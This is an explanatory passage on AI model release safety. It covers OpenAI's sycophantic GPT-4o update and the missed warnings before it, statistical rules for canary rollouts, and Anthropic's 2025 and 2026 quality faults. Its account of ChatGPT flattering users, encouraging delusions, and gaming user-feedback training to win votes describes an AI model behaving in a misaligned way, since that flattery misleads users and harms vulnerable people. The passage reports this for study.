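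According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many candidate versions, used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful, and compared those in A/B tests with some of ChatGPT's users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before release, OpenAI's experts also spend time talking with a model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a clearer warning: according to their sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion never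 became part of the formal review. But if the reporters are right, OpenAI's staff had already identified the problem, and the company failed to act on it when deciding on the release.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' impressions against good test scores and favourable A/B results, and chose to launch.

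The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use, including user feedback, over the next two days. Users complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began returning traffic to an earlier version. This took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that the older version was serving all users by late Tuesday.

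The rollback restored a model that was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman had already written that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Since March, some users had also been sending him and other executives puzzling emails about their extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Comparing HH, the new version, with GG could show only how much worse HH was. OpenAI also needed an absolute limit on sycophancy, which both versions might have failed.

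The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so these cases are not evidence about it in particular, but they suggest that much of the danger remained after it was rolled back.

### Why a bigger A/B test might have made things worse

The A/B test may have worked exactly as designed. It asked whether users liked HH, and on average they probably did. Suppose the share of thumbs-up votes, V, depends on how good an answer is, Q, and how flattering it is, S. For small changes,

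ΔV = a·ΔQ + b·ΔS

where a and b are both positive. If the new version is worse but much more flattering, ΔQ is negative and ΔV can still be positive. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of ΔV, but it doesn't separate the two terms.

For example, suppose the new version raises the thumbs-up share from 80 to 81 percent. With 5,000 votes on each version, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if users liked the two equally, so managers might listen to experts who dislike the new version. With 50,000 votes on each, the chance falls below one in 10,000, and the same objections look like a matter of taste. But a larger sample doesn't fix a measure that rewards the fault. The section on statistical rules covers how large samples need to be.

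A longer test could have helped if people tire of flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But some users become attached to a flattering model, and they would keep returning during a longer test. Fortune (2026) reports that some users protested when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because they found its replacement cold. OpenAI said that 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day.

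The votes were also flawed as evidence because OpenAI had used thumbs data in training. Training had pushed the model towards answers that win votes, including by flattery, and the A/B test then helped choose the candidate that users liked best. A good test result was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict votes and that GPT-4o learned to exploit its weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback.

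Using human preferences in training doesn't always have this effect. *Who's in Charge?* also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how often Claude did so. The preference model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which fits OpenAI's explanation that its main training signal had been restraining sycophancy until the new signal weakened its influence.

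The complaints that exposed the fault came after a full release, when people posted their strangest conversations and saw that others had similar ones. In a small A/B test, far fewer people get the new version and most of them don't know it, so a user who receives absurd praise may take it for a one-off. OpenAI could have looked for the pattern itself by giving both versions a fixed set of questions, kept out of training, in which the user is plainly wrong.

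In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post commenting on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) wrote that the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule its expert testers' vibe checks. The criticism is fair here, but always deferring to the experts would also have drawbacks. Lambert points out that new models often feel strange in ways that are hard to pin down. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to versions that turn out well, so outsiders can't tell how much weight their doubts deserve. A sensible compromise is to delay the launch for a few days when testers have such a doubt, while someone builds a test for it.

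### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B experiments, let volunteers try a model before launch in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, it had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities.

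OpenAI has kept some of these promises. Users can now choose a personality, and the company's release notes have recorded changes as small as a new system prompt. There is also evidence of progress on sycophancy. *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*, an article in the French edition of Tom's Hardware, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic answers than earlier versions. It also reports that OpenAI worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a new test of how its models respond to people in distress, and that Transluce, an outside non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage delusions or dependence.

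Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became more than twice as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's own measurements. But the company measured the problem and published the figures, and it had done neither for sycophancy in April 2025.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it will block a launch over behaviour. But that model could take harmful actions through its tools, so the case for caution was much stronger than it would be for an irritating personality. It is harder to tell from outside whether OpenAI would now stop a chatbot that users loved but a few experts distrusted.

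The commercial pressure to launch such a chatbot remains. In August 2025 OpenAI said it still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

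## Statistical rules for stopping a rollout

Even a good measure of quality varies by chance, so engineers need a rule for deciding when a difference between the canary and the baseline is large enough to stop the rollout. Any such rule can stop a good version (a false alarm) or pass a bad one (a missed regression). Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it stops a new version that is no different from the old one. Its power is the probability that it stops a version that is worse by a stated amount. By convention, statisticians often aim for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent.

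Suppose 10 of every 100 releases contain a regression of the stated size. A test with these settings will stop 8 of them and miss 2. It will also stop 4 or 5 of the 90 good releases, so more than a third of its alarms will be false. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more regressions, and only more data can reduce both. The right balance depends on the harm each error would do. A false alarm on a chatbot update does little harm because the team can usually retry the next day, but a missed regression in an agent that deletes files may do permanent damage.

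### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The 5 percent applies to a test that engineers run once, on an amount of data they chose in advance. In a rollout, they want to check often so they can stop a bad version early. Suppose the two versions are identical and an engineer tests them after 10,000 requests and again after 20,000. The first check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the second used only new data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. Half of the data in the second check is old, so the two results often agree, and the true figure is 8.3 percent. It keeps rising with more checks at equal intervals:

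| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

An engineer who never stopped checking would almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 canaries in which both versions were identical, and ran a test after every new pair of measurements, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 simulations. At the 64 percent rate, a team would stop about 58 of the 90 good releases in the example above.

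The three researchers worked at Netflix, where they had seen developers repeat tests in this way to catch regressions early. They warn that false alarms erode trust in canary tests and send developers looking for faults that don't exist.

### Kayenta, the tool of 2018

The developers were using Kayenta, a canary-analysis tool that works with Spinnaker, a platform for automating software releases. Google and Netflix released Kayenta as open-source software in April 2018 (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that the system starts a fresh copy of the old version beside the canary, typically with three servers for each. Servers that have been running for weeks have full caches, so comparing them with a new canary would be unfair.

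Kayenta tests each metric separately and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the thresholds a team sets, a high score continues the release, a low score triggers a rollback, and a marginal score can send the decision to a person. Netflix needed to automate these judgments because it expected to make thousands of them a day. At that volume, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would stop dozens of good releases a day.

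Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default procedure, which uses the Mann–Whitney test. This test ranks the measurements from both versions together and checks whether one version's tend to rank higher. Kayenta calculates a 98 percent confidence interval for the difference and flags a metric only if the whole interval lies outside a band around zero. The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference on each side. If the interval is symmetrical, the estimate must therefore be at least 3.1 times its standard error (its typical chance variation), compared with 2.3 without the band. If the measurements are independent, a single check of one metric raises a false alarm only about once in 500 times.

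This strictness makes regressions easier to miss. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23 percent although the team's limit is 20 percent, and the canary passes because the data are too noisy. The combined score can also hide a fault. If one metric out of 20 in a group fails, the group still scores 95, unless the team has marked that metric as critical. By default, Kayenta leaves out metrics without data, and a group with no data scores 100. The canary fails automatically only when at least half of all metrics are missing. A new version that breaks its logging could therefore pass more easily than one that logs its errors. Teams should use the setting that counts missing data as a failure.

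Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends collecting at least 50 data points per metric in each run and planning for analyses that last several hours. Teams can still check the results repeatedly during that time. According to Armory's *Use Automatic Canary Analysis in Spinnaker*, checking every five minutes produces 12 comparisons an hour, and each one uses all the data since the start by default. On that schedule, an ordinary test at the 5 percent significance level would stop about a fifth of good canaries within the first hour. Kayenta's stricter threshold lowers this risk, but the procedure doesn't adjust for the number of checks.

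Google Cloud advises teams to test their analysis on a version they know is good and on one they have deliberately broken, to check for both false alarms and missed faults. A single trial of each will reveal a badly configured tool, but measuring a 5 percent false-alarm rate would take hundreds of trials.

### How a sequential test works

A sequential test allows engineers to check after every request without exceeding the promised false-alarm rate. Abraham Wald published tests of this kind in 1945. Suppose the canary and the baseline receive equal numbers of requests and engineers count complaints. If the versions are equally good, each new complaint is equally likely to come from either one. If the canary's complaint rate is 1.2 percent and the baseline's is 1.0, then 6 of every 11 complaints will come from the canary. The engineers keep a score, which starts at 1, and follow three rules:

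1. When a complaint comes from the canary, they multiply the score by 12/11.
2. When it comes from the baseline, they multiply the score by 10/11.
3. If the score reaches 20, they stop the rollout.

When the versions are equally good, the average of the two multipliers is exactly 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar. The gambler's chance of ever holding 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, so the engineers' false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent, however often they check the score.

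The score takes an average of about 33,000 requests per version to reach 20 if the canary's true complaint rate is 1.2 percent, but only about 3,800 if the rate is 2 percent. A large regression therefore ends the test early, before it affects as many users, even if the engineers don't know its size beforehand.

Many teams also want to know how large the difference is. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval method captures the true value 95 percent of the time, provided engineers use it only once. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recalculated as data arrive, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. Engineers can therefore stop as soon as an interval excludes zero.

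One simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5 percent risk of error among all possible checks. The first check gets 3.04 percent, the second 0.76 percent, the third 0.34 percent, and so on in proportion to 1/n². These shares never add up to more than 5 percent, even over infinitely many checks. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one because it is allowed a smaller risk of error. Later methods give narrower intervals for the same total risk.

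### Netflix's method

Lindon and colleagues used confidence sequences to build a canary test that compares whole distributions instead of averages. One of Netflix's main measures is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. Two versions can have the same average delay even if one produces more very long delays. An extra second also matters more to someone with a slow connection who is already waiting than to someone whose videos start at once.

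For a language model, this approach could catch a change in the spread of answer lengths that leaves the average the same.

The method has four steps:

1. For each version, software calculates the share of measurements at or below every value x. This produces a curve, F(x), that rises from 0 to 1.
2. It draws a band of width ε above and below each curve. The bands form a confidence sequence, so they hold for all values of x and at every check.
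3. It looks for a place where the two bands separate. For delays, it raises an alarm if the canary's curve is clearly lower anywhere, because fewer of the canary's videos have then started by that time.
4. If the bands still overlap, the test continues until the data rule out any gap larger than a tolerance τ, which the developers choose in advance.

If the canary's curve is never below the baseline's, the canary is at least as good for anyone who prefers shorter delays, so developers don't have to agree on how much worse a ten-second delay is than a five-second one.

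After n measurements of a version, the width of its band is

ε = 0.85 √{[ln ln(e·n) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] / n}

where α is that version's share of the false-alarm rate, normally half the total. For a total of 5 percent, ε is about 0.089 after 1,000 measurements and 0.009 after 100,000. An alarm requires the observed curves to differ by more than the two widths together, which is about 18 percentage points at 1,000 measurements per version and 1.8 points at 100,000. A similar band for a single check would need only about a quarter as much data to detect the same gap. That is the price of being free to look at any time. In return, a team that can tolerate a gap of 5 points is certain to get an answer within about 52,000 measurements per version.

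In the simulation with identical versions, this method raised no false alarms. Its guarantee covers an unlimited number of checks, so the method is more conservative than necessary over any limited period.

Lindon and colleagues describe two canaries at Netflix, both with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In one, videos were slow to start, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the estimated increase in the median delay was between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other, a bug prevented videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. They say the earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or longer. These examples show how quickly the test can work when a service produces enough events, but the company selected them, and two successes can't show how often the test misses a regression.

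This method is much slower to detect changes in rare complaints. Its band is equally wide everywhere on the curve, although a sample measures a share near 1 percent much more precisely than one near 50 percent. If engineers recorded each request as complaint or no complaint, and the complaint rate rose from 1.0 to 1.2 percent, the bands would take about 8 million requests per version to separate. Netflix handles events such as errors by comparing the times between them. By the same formula, that would still take roughly 650,000 requests, compared with 33,000 for the simple score above. A general method can detect changes nobody expected, but it is slow to detect a specific one.

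The guarantee also assumes that events arrive at a steady rate during the test. This is reasonable for a test lasting 11 seconds but less so for one that runs overnight while traffic falls. Lindon and colleagues suggest comparing each version's share of the events instead, as the score does. If complaints about both versions halve at night, each new complaint is still equally likely to come from either version.

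### How many requests a test needs

For a test that engineers run once, with equal numbers of requests to each version, the sample needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the complaint rates of the old and new versions. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent, counting differences in either direction, gives the 1.96, and a power of 80 percent gives the 0.84. Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 percent takes about 43,000 requests per version, the n used earlier to calculate the harm done before a rollback.

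The number of requests needed to detect a fault is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates, so a fault that affects only some requests is very hard to detect in the overall rate. Suppose complaints double from 1 to 2 percent, but only in 0.8 percent of requests, the share that Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 affected at first. The overall complaint rate rises from 1 percent to 1.008 percent, and detecting that takes about 24 million requests per version. If engineers test the affected requests separately, they need only about 2,300 of them per version, which they can collect from about 290,000 total requests to each version, about 1/84 of the pooled figure.

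Engineers can test a slice of traffic separately only if their records contain something that identifies the affected requests, such as the language, the length of the text or the server that answered. They seldom know in advance which slice to test, so they have to test many. If they test 100 independent slices at the 5 percent significance level, a good release will produce five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is over 99 percent.

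The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of slices. With 100 slices, each is tested at 0.05 percent, and the number of requests needed per slice rises from 2,300 to about 5,500, which is still far fewer than the pooled test requires. With 1,000 slices, the number rises only to about 7,100.

| Change to detect | Requests per version | Time at 100,000 a day |
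|---|---|---|
| Complaints rise from 1.0% to 1.2% everywhere | 43,000 | 10 hours |
| Complaints double in 0.8% of requests, pooled test | 24 million | 8 months |
| The same change, testing only the affected slice | 290,000 | 3 days |
| The same change, testing 100 slices | 690,000 | 7 days |

The times are for a service with 10 million requests a day, a 1 percent canary and a baseline group of the same size. Smaller slices take proportionally longer. A team that tests slices repeatedly also needs to allow for the number of checks, for example by running a sequential test on each slice at the stricter level.

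Comparing the two versions on the same requests can reduce the numbers further. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the request provides no evidence about which version is better. Only the requests on which one version succeeds and the other fails count. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* gives the sample size for such a test as

n = (z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

where δ is the difference in accuracy and ψ is the share of requests on which exactly one version is right. The two z values play the same role as 1.96 and 0.84 above. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 89 percent takes about 14,700 requests per version if the versions answer different requests. With the same requests, it takes about 7,800 if ψ is 10 percent and 1,600 if ψ is 2 percent. Replays and shadow runs make this comparison possible. A canary can too, if the company generates the old version's answers in the background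 and has some way to grade both.

### Rare events and the rule of three

Some faults are so rare that a team may see none during the whole canary. The calculation used earlier for the 20 preview organisations also works for requests. If a fault occurs independently in a proportion p of them, the highest plausible rate is again the one that leaves a 5 percent chance of seeing none in n requests:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

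Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a canary handles 100,000 requests without a serious incident, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 100,000. At 10 million requests a day, that could mean 300 incidents daily after full release.

The same formula gives the number of requests needed to see a fault at least once. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million requests, a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires about 30 million requests. The 1 percent canary above would take 300 days to handle that many, while the full service would take three days. These figures assume that someone recognises the faulty answer when it occurs.

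Comparing the fault rates of two versions takes even longer. If the old version has the fault once in 10 million requests and the new one twice, a test with 80 percent power needs about 235 million requests per version. For faults this rare, counting more common warning signs works better for companies. For example, attempts to delete files without permission should be more frequent than successful deletions if another safeguard blocks most attempts.

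### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

Suppose a team runs a canary with 5,000 requests to each version and receives 50 complaints about the old version (1.0 percent) and 60 about the new one (1.2 percent). The difference is not statistically significant, so a tool that uses an ordinary significance test would pass the release. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.6. The new version could be slightly better, or it could increase complaints by more than half. If the true rise were 0.2 points, a test of this size would detect it only about 16 percent of the time.

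An ordinary statistical test assumes that the versions are the same and looks for evidence that they differ. With little data it rarely finds any, so a team can get almost any change through by running a short canary. A "pass" in Kayenta means only that the test found no such evidence, since Spinnaker defines it as "No significant difference detected".

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin M, the largest increase in complaints it is willing to accept. It then assumes that the new version is worse by at least M, and passes it only if the data contradict that assumption. In practice, the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase must be below M. With a margin of 0.2 points, results might look like this:

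| Interval for the increase in complaints, in percentage points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.6 | Too few data to decide |
| −0.1 to 0.15 | No worse than the margin allows |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Worse, but within the margin |
| 0.25 to 0.6 | Worse by more than the margin |

An ordinary test would pass the first canary and stop the third. The non-inferiority test would hold back the first and pass the third, which is more sensible if 0.2 points is tolerable.

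If both versions have a true complaint rate of 1 percent, the team needs about 39,000 requests per version for an 80 percent chance of passing with a margin of 0.2 points. Halving the margin to 0.1 points raises the requirement to about 155,000. A team that wants a short canary may therefore be tempted to choose a generous margin. It should set the margin before the rollout, based on how much harm it would accept.

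Netflix's tolerance rule is a sequential version of the same idea. A release passes only when the confidence sequence rules out a difference larger than τ, so it can't pass just because too little data was collected. The result still depends on choosing a good measure. A non-inferiority test on thumbs-up votes would have passed OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 if users did prefer it.

### When one user sends many requests

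The calculations so far treat every request as independent evidence. But someone who is unhappy with one answer is more likely to be unhappy with the next, perhaps because they keep asking about the same difficult program. If each user sends m requests and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, which raises the 43,000 requests to about 124,000. A thousand requests from ten people who send 100 each would be worth only about 92 independent requests. The factor is even larger when a few users send most of the requests.

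Agents make the problem worse because a single task can involve many model calls. Gretz and colleagues published recordings of 10,056 agent sessions containing 241,674 model calls, an average of 24 per session. A mistake early in a session can cause all the later calls to fail, so a dashboard that counts failed calls may show 20 failures from one mistake.

Ignoring the correlation makes the results look more precise than they are and raises the false-alarm rate. This matters even more in a non-inferiority test, where an interval that is too narrow could let a harmful version pass. Sequential tests do not solve the problem, because their usual guarantee also assumes independent observations. The safest solution is to analyse the data in the same units that the router assigned. If it assigned users to versions, engineers can calculate one complaint rate per user and compare those rates between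 versions.

### Rolling back while the world changes

Sample-size formulas also assume that the canary period resembles the period after it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* tested what happens when this assumption fails. The researchers simulated models making predictions as conditions changed, using 13 data streams on subjects such as electricity prices, airline flights and insects. Eight streams were real, and the other five were real streams with added changes or corrupted data. When a model's accuracy fell, a policy could retrain it on recent data, alert a person or return to an earlier model.

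Each retrained model had to pass a canary in two stages. It first served 20 percent of cases until 300 of its predictions were labelled with the correct answer. Labels arrived 800 cases late. The new model then served all cases until another 600 were labelled, while the old model made predictions in the background. If the new model's accuracy fell too far below the old one's, the policy rolled it back.

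The researchers scored each policy by its number of correct predictions, minus penalties for its actions. When retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, using the canary usually made the score worse. They added it to a simple policy that otherwise deployed every retrained model at once, and the score fell on 11 of the 13 streams and rose on one. Removing the canary from their full policy also disabled rollback, and the score rose on 11 streams and fell on one.

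One reason was that the canary rejected many models that would have been improvements. On a stream of forest data, the simple policy with a canary made 57 rollbacks per run and ended with about 18,600 fewer correct predictions out of 581,000. The canary's two stages also lasted about 3,700 cases, including the wait for labels. On the electricity stream, a detector reported a change about every 1,700 cases, so the conditions a model was trained for might already have gone by the time it passed.

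The full policy did better where changes were further apart. On an insect stream with at least 25,000 cases between changes, it beat the simple policy without a canary. This fits the researchers' prediction that retraining and testing together must take less time than the gap between changes. The evidence is limited, because they could check the prediction on only seven streams, and one favourable result reversed when they used a different type of model.

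Rollback also failed in the case that seemed to need it most, when a policy might train a new model on bad data. To test this, the researchers corrupted some of the airline data subtly enough to evade their automatic filter. After the corruption began, the full policy rolled back at least one model for poor performance in 22 of 30 runs. It still made fewer correct predictions than the simple policy in all 30, partly because it trained its new models on fewer examples.

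These results are a poor guide to whether chatbots need canaries. The experiments used small decision trees and simulated traffic, and counted every wrong prediction equally. In a fast-changing stream the old model is already failing, so delaying its replacement leads to more errors. A chatbot that worked well last week will usually still work well today, and the worst answer from its replacement could do far more damage than one wrong electricity forecast. The results are more relevant to spam filters and misuse detectors, which have to keep up with people who change their methods. Even in the experiments, the full policy became more competitive when retraining carried a larger penalty. With the penalty set at 100 wrong predictions, it beat the simple policy on five streams.

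The study compared purely random routing with a method that spread the canary's cases evenly through the stream. On the electricity data, even spreading made the estimate of accuracy 2.3 times more precise but did not improve the final score, although it did on two other streams. A very precise measurement of 300 cases can still mislead if the next 10,000 are different. For example, a chatbot canary that runs only during the school holidays can measure complaints exactly for that period but give a wrong estimate for term time.

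The rollback rule in these experiments also had the problem of repeated checks, because it compared the two models' accuracy several times during each stage without adjusting the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that this raises the rate of false rollbacks and name a confidence sequence as one alternative. A confidence sequence would control false alarms caused by chance, but it could not make the canary period more typical of the future.

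A team must also decide how long to wait after a rollback before it tries another update. The researchers compared a fixed waiting period with one that ended early once the data were clean again, and found no clear difference in the score. They then built a stream in which a real change followed soon after a period of corrupted data. In all 30 runs, the fixed wait of 5,000 cases was still blocking retraining when the change arrived, while the flexible wait had already ended. Accuracy was 67 percent with the flexible wait and 62 percent with the fixed one. The researchers designed this stream to produce the problem, so the result shows that a fixed wait can lower accuracy but not how often it will.

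## How small and overlapping changes pass unnoticed

The statistical rules described so far compare one new version with one old version. Large AI services can rarely isolate one change like this, because several teams may change the model, servers, prompts and application in the same week. Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of faults that spread under these conditions. In both cases, users complained for weeks before the company could explain the problems.

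### Three faults in Claude's servers, August to September 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's router began sending some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. These servers gave worse answers to short requests. At first the fault affected only 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way a service spreads requests over its machines, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16 percent.

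About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, and some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. The fault was rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, but it took until 18 September to reach every platform.

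On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until engineers rolled the change back on 2 September.

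The history of the last fault goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token if the temperature, a setting for randomness, was zero. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, rewrote the code that selects tokens, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date of this change.

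The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The results could also depend on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. They confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. They also rolled it back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug on it.

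Anthropic's public notices show how slowly the faults became clear. On 9 September, the company announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of entries on its status page, that it had resolved two faults. It did not mention the corrupted output, whose cause engineers had rolled back a week earlier, and it was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It published a full account of all three faults on 17 September.

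### Why the canaries and evaluations missed them

Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and canary groups. Its evaluations were noisy and did not capture the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a wrong token breaks a program, the model may see the error message and fix the program. The evaluation will still record a success, even though the user has waited longer and may have paid for the extra work.

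Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users but made the bad answers harder to find and reproduce. Complaints seemed to contradict each other because each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on each platform. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

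Canaries are also bad at catching routing errors. If the canary and the baseline receive their requests through the same faulty router, both get worse, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

Some critics thought that Anthropic had relied too much on statistical evaluation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on Hacker News, who noticed that unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, seemed to be missing. This is a good objection for the token-selection bug, because engineers could have compared the approximate method with an exact one on many batch sizes without involving any users. Such a test might still have passed, however, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending on what ran before and after it.

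### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

The second account is about the application around the model. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

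On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make Claude Code sessions resume faster after more than an hour idle. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

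This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by employees. A test that starts a new session and finishes within an hour can't trigger the fault. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. The company's evaluations had shown no regression during several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits on 20 April.

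InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Anthropic employees gave little warning because many of them were using different builds of Claude Code from the public. The article also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 of her own session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing files first. The symptoms she reported closely fit Anthropic's explanation, although the company has not verified every claim.

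After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. These remedies mainly targeted the servers, which were working properly in 2026. After the three 2026 changes, Anthropic also promised to run broad evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, have more employees use the public build, and add soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce intelligence. Its account mentions no canary for any of the three changes.

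A canary would probably have caught the deletion bug if engineers had compared how often each version failed to reuse cached text, since the bug caused such failures at every turn. The limit on answer length would have been harder to catch because it was meant to shorten answers, and a dashboard of answer lengths would have shown it working as intended.

### Dilution

The same fault can look small or large depending on whether engineers count affected requests or affected users. Even at the initial rate of 0.8 percent, a user who sent 45 requests would have had a 30 percent chance of at least one misrouting, if the router had chosen requests independently. Sticky routing concentrates the same number of errors on fewer users, so each of them sees more. A dashboard that averages over all requests doesn't show how errors are distributed among users, and as the earlier calculations showed, detecting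 a fault this diluted takes a far larger sample.

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a similar case. Complaints about Codex, the company's coding agent, had increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025, but neither the Codex team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. In a week-long investigation, the team found no single large cause but several small ones, including some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

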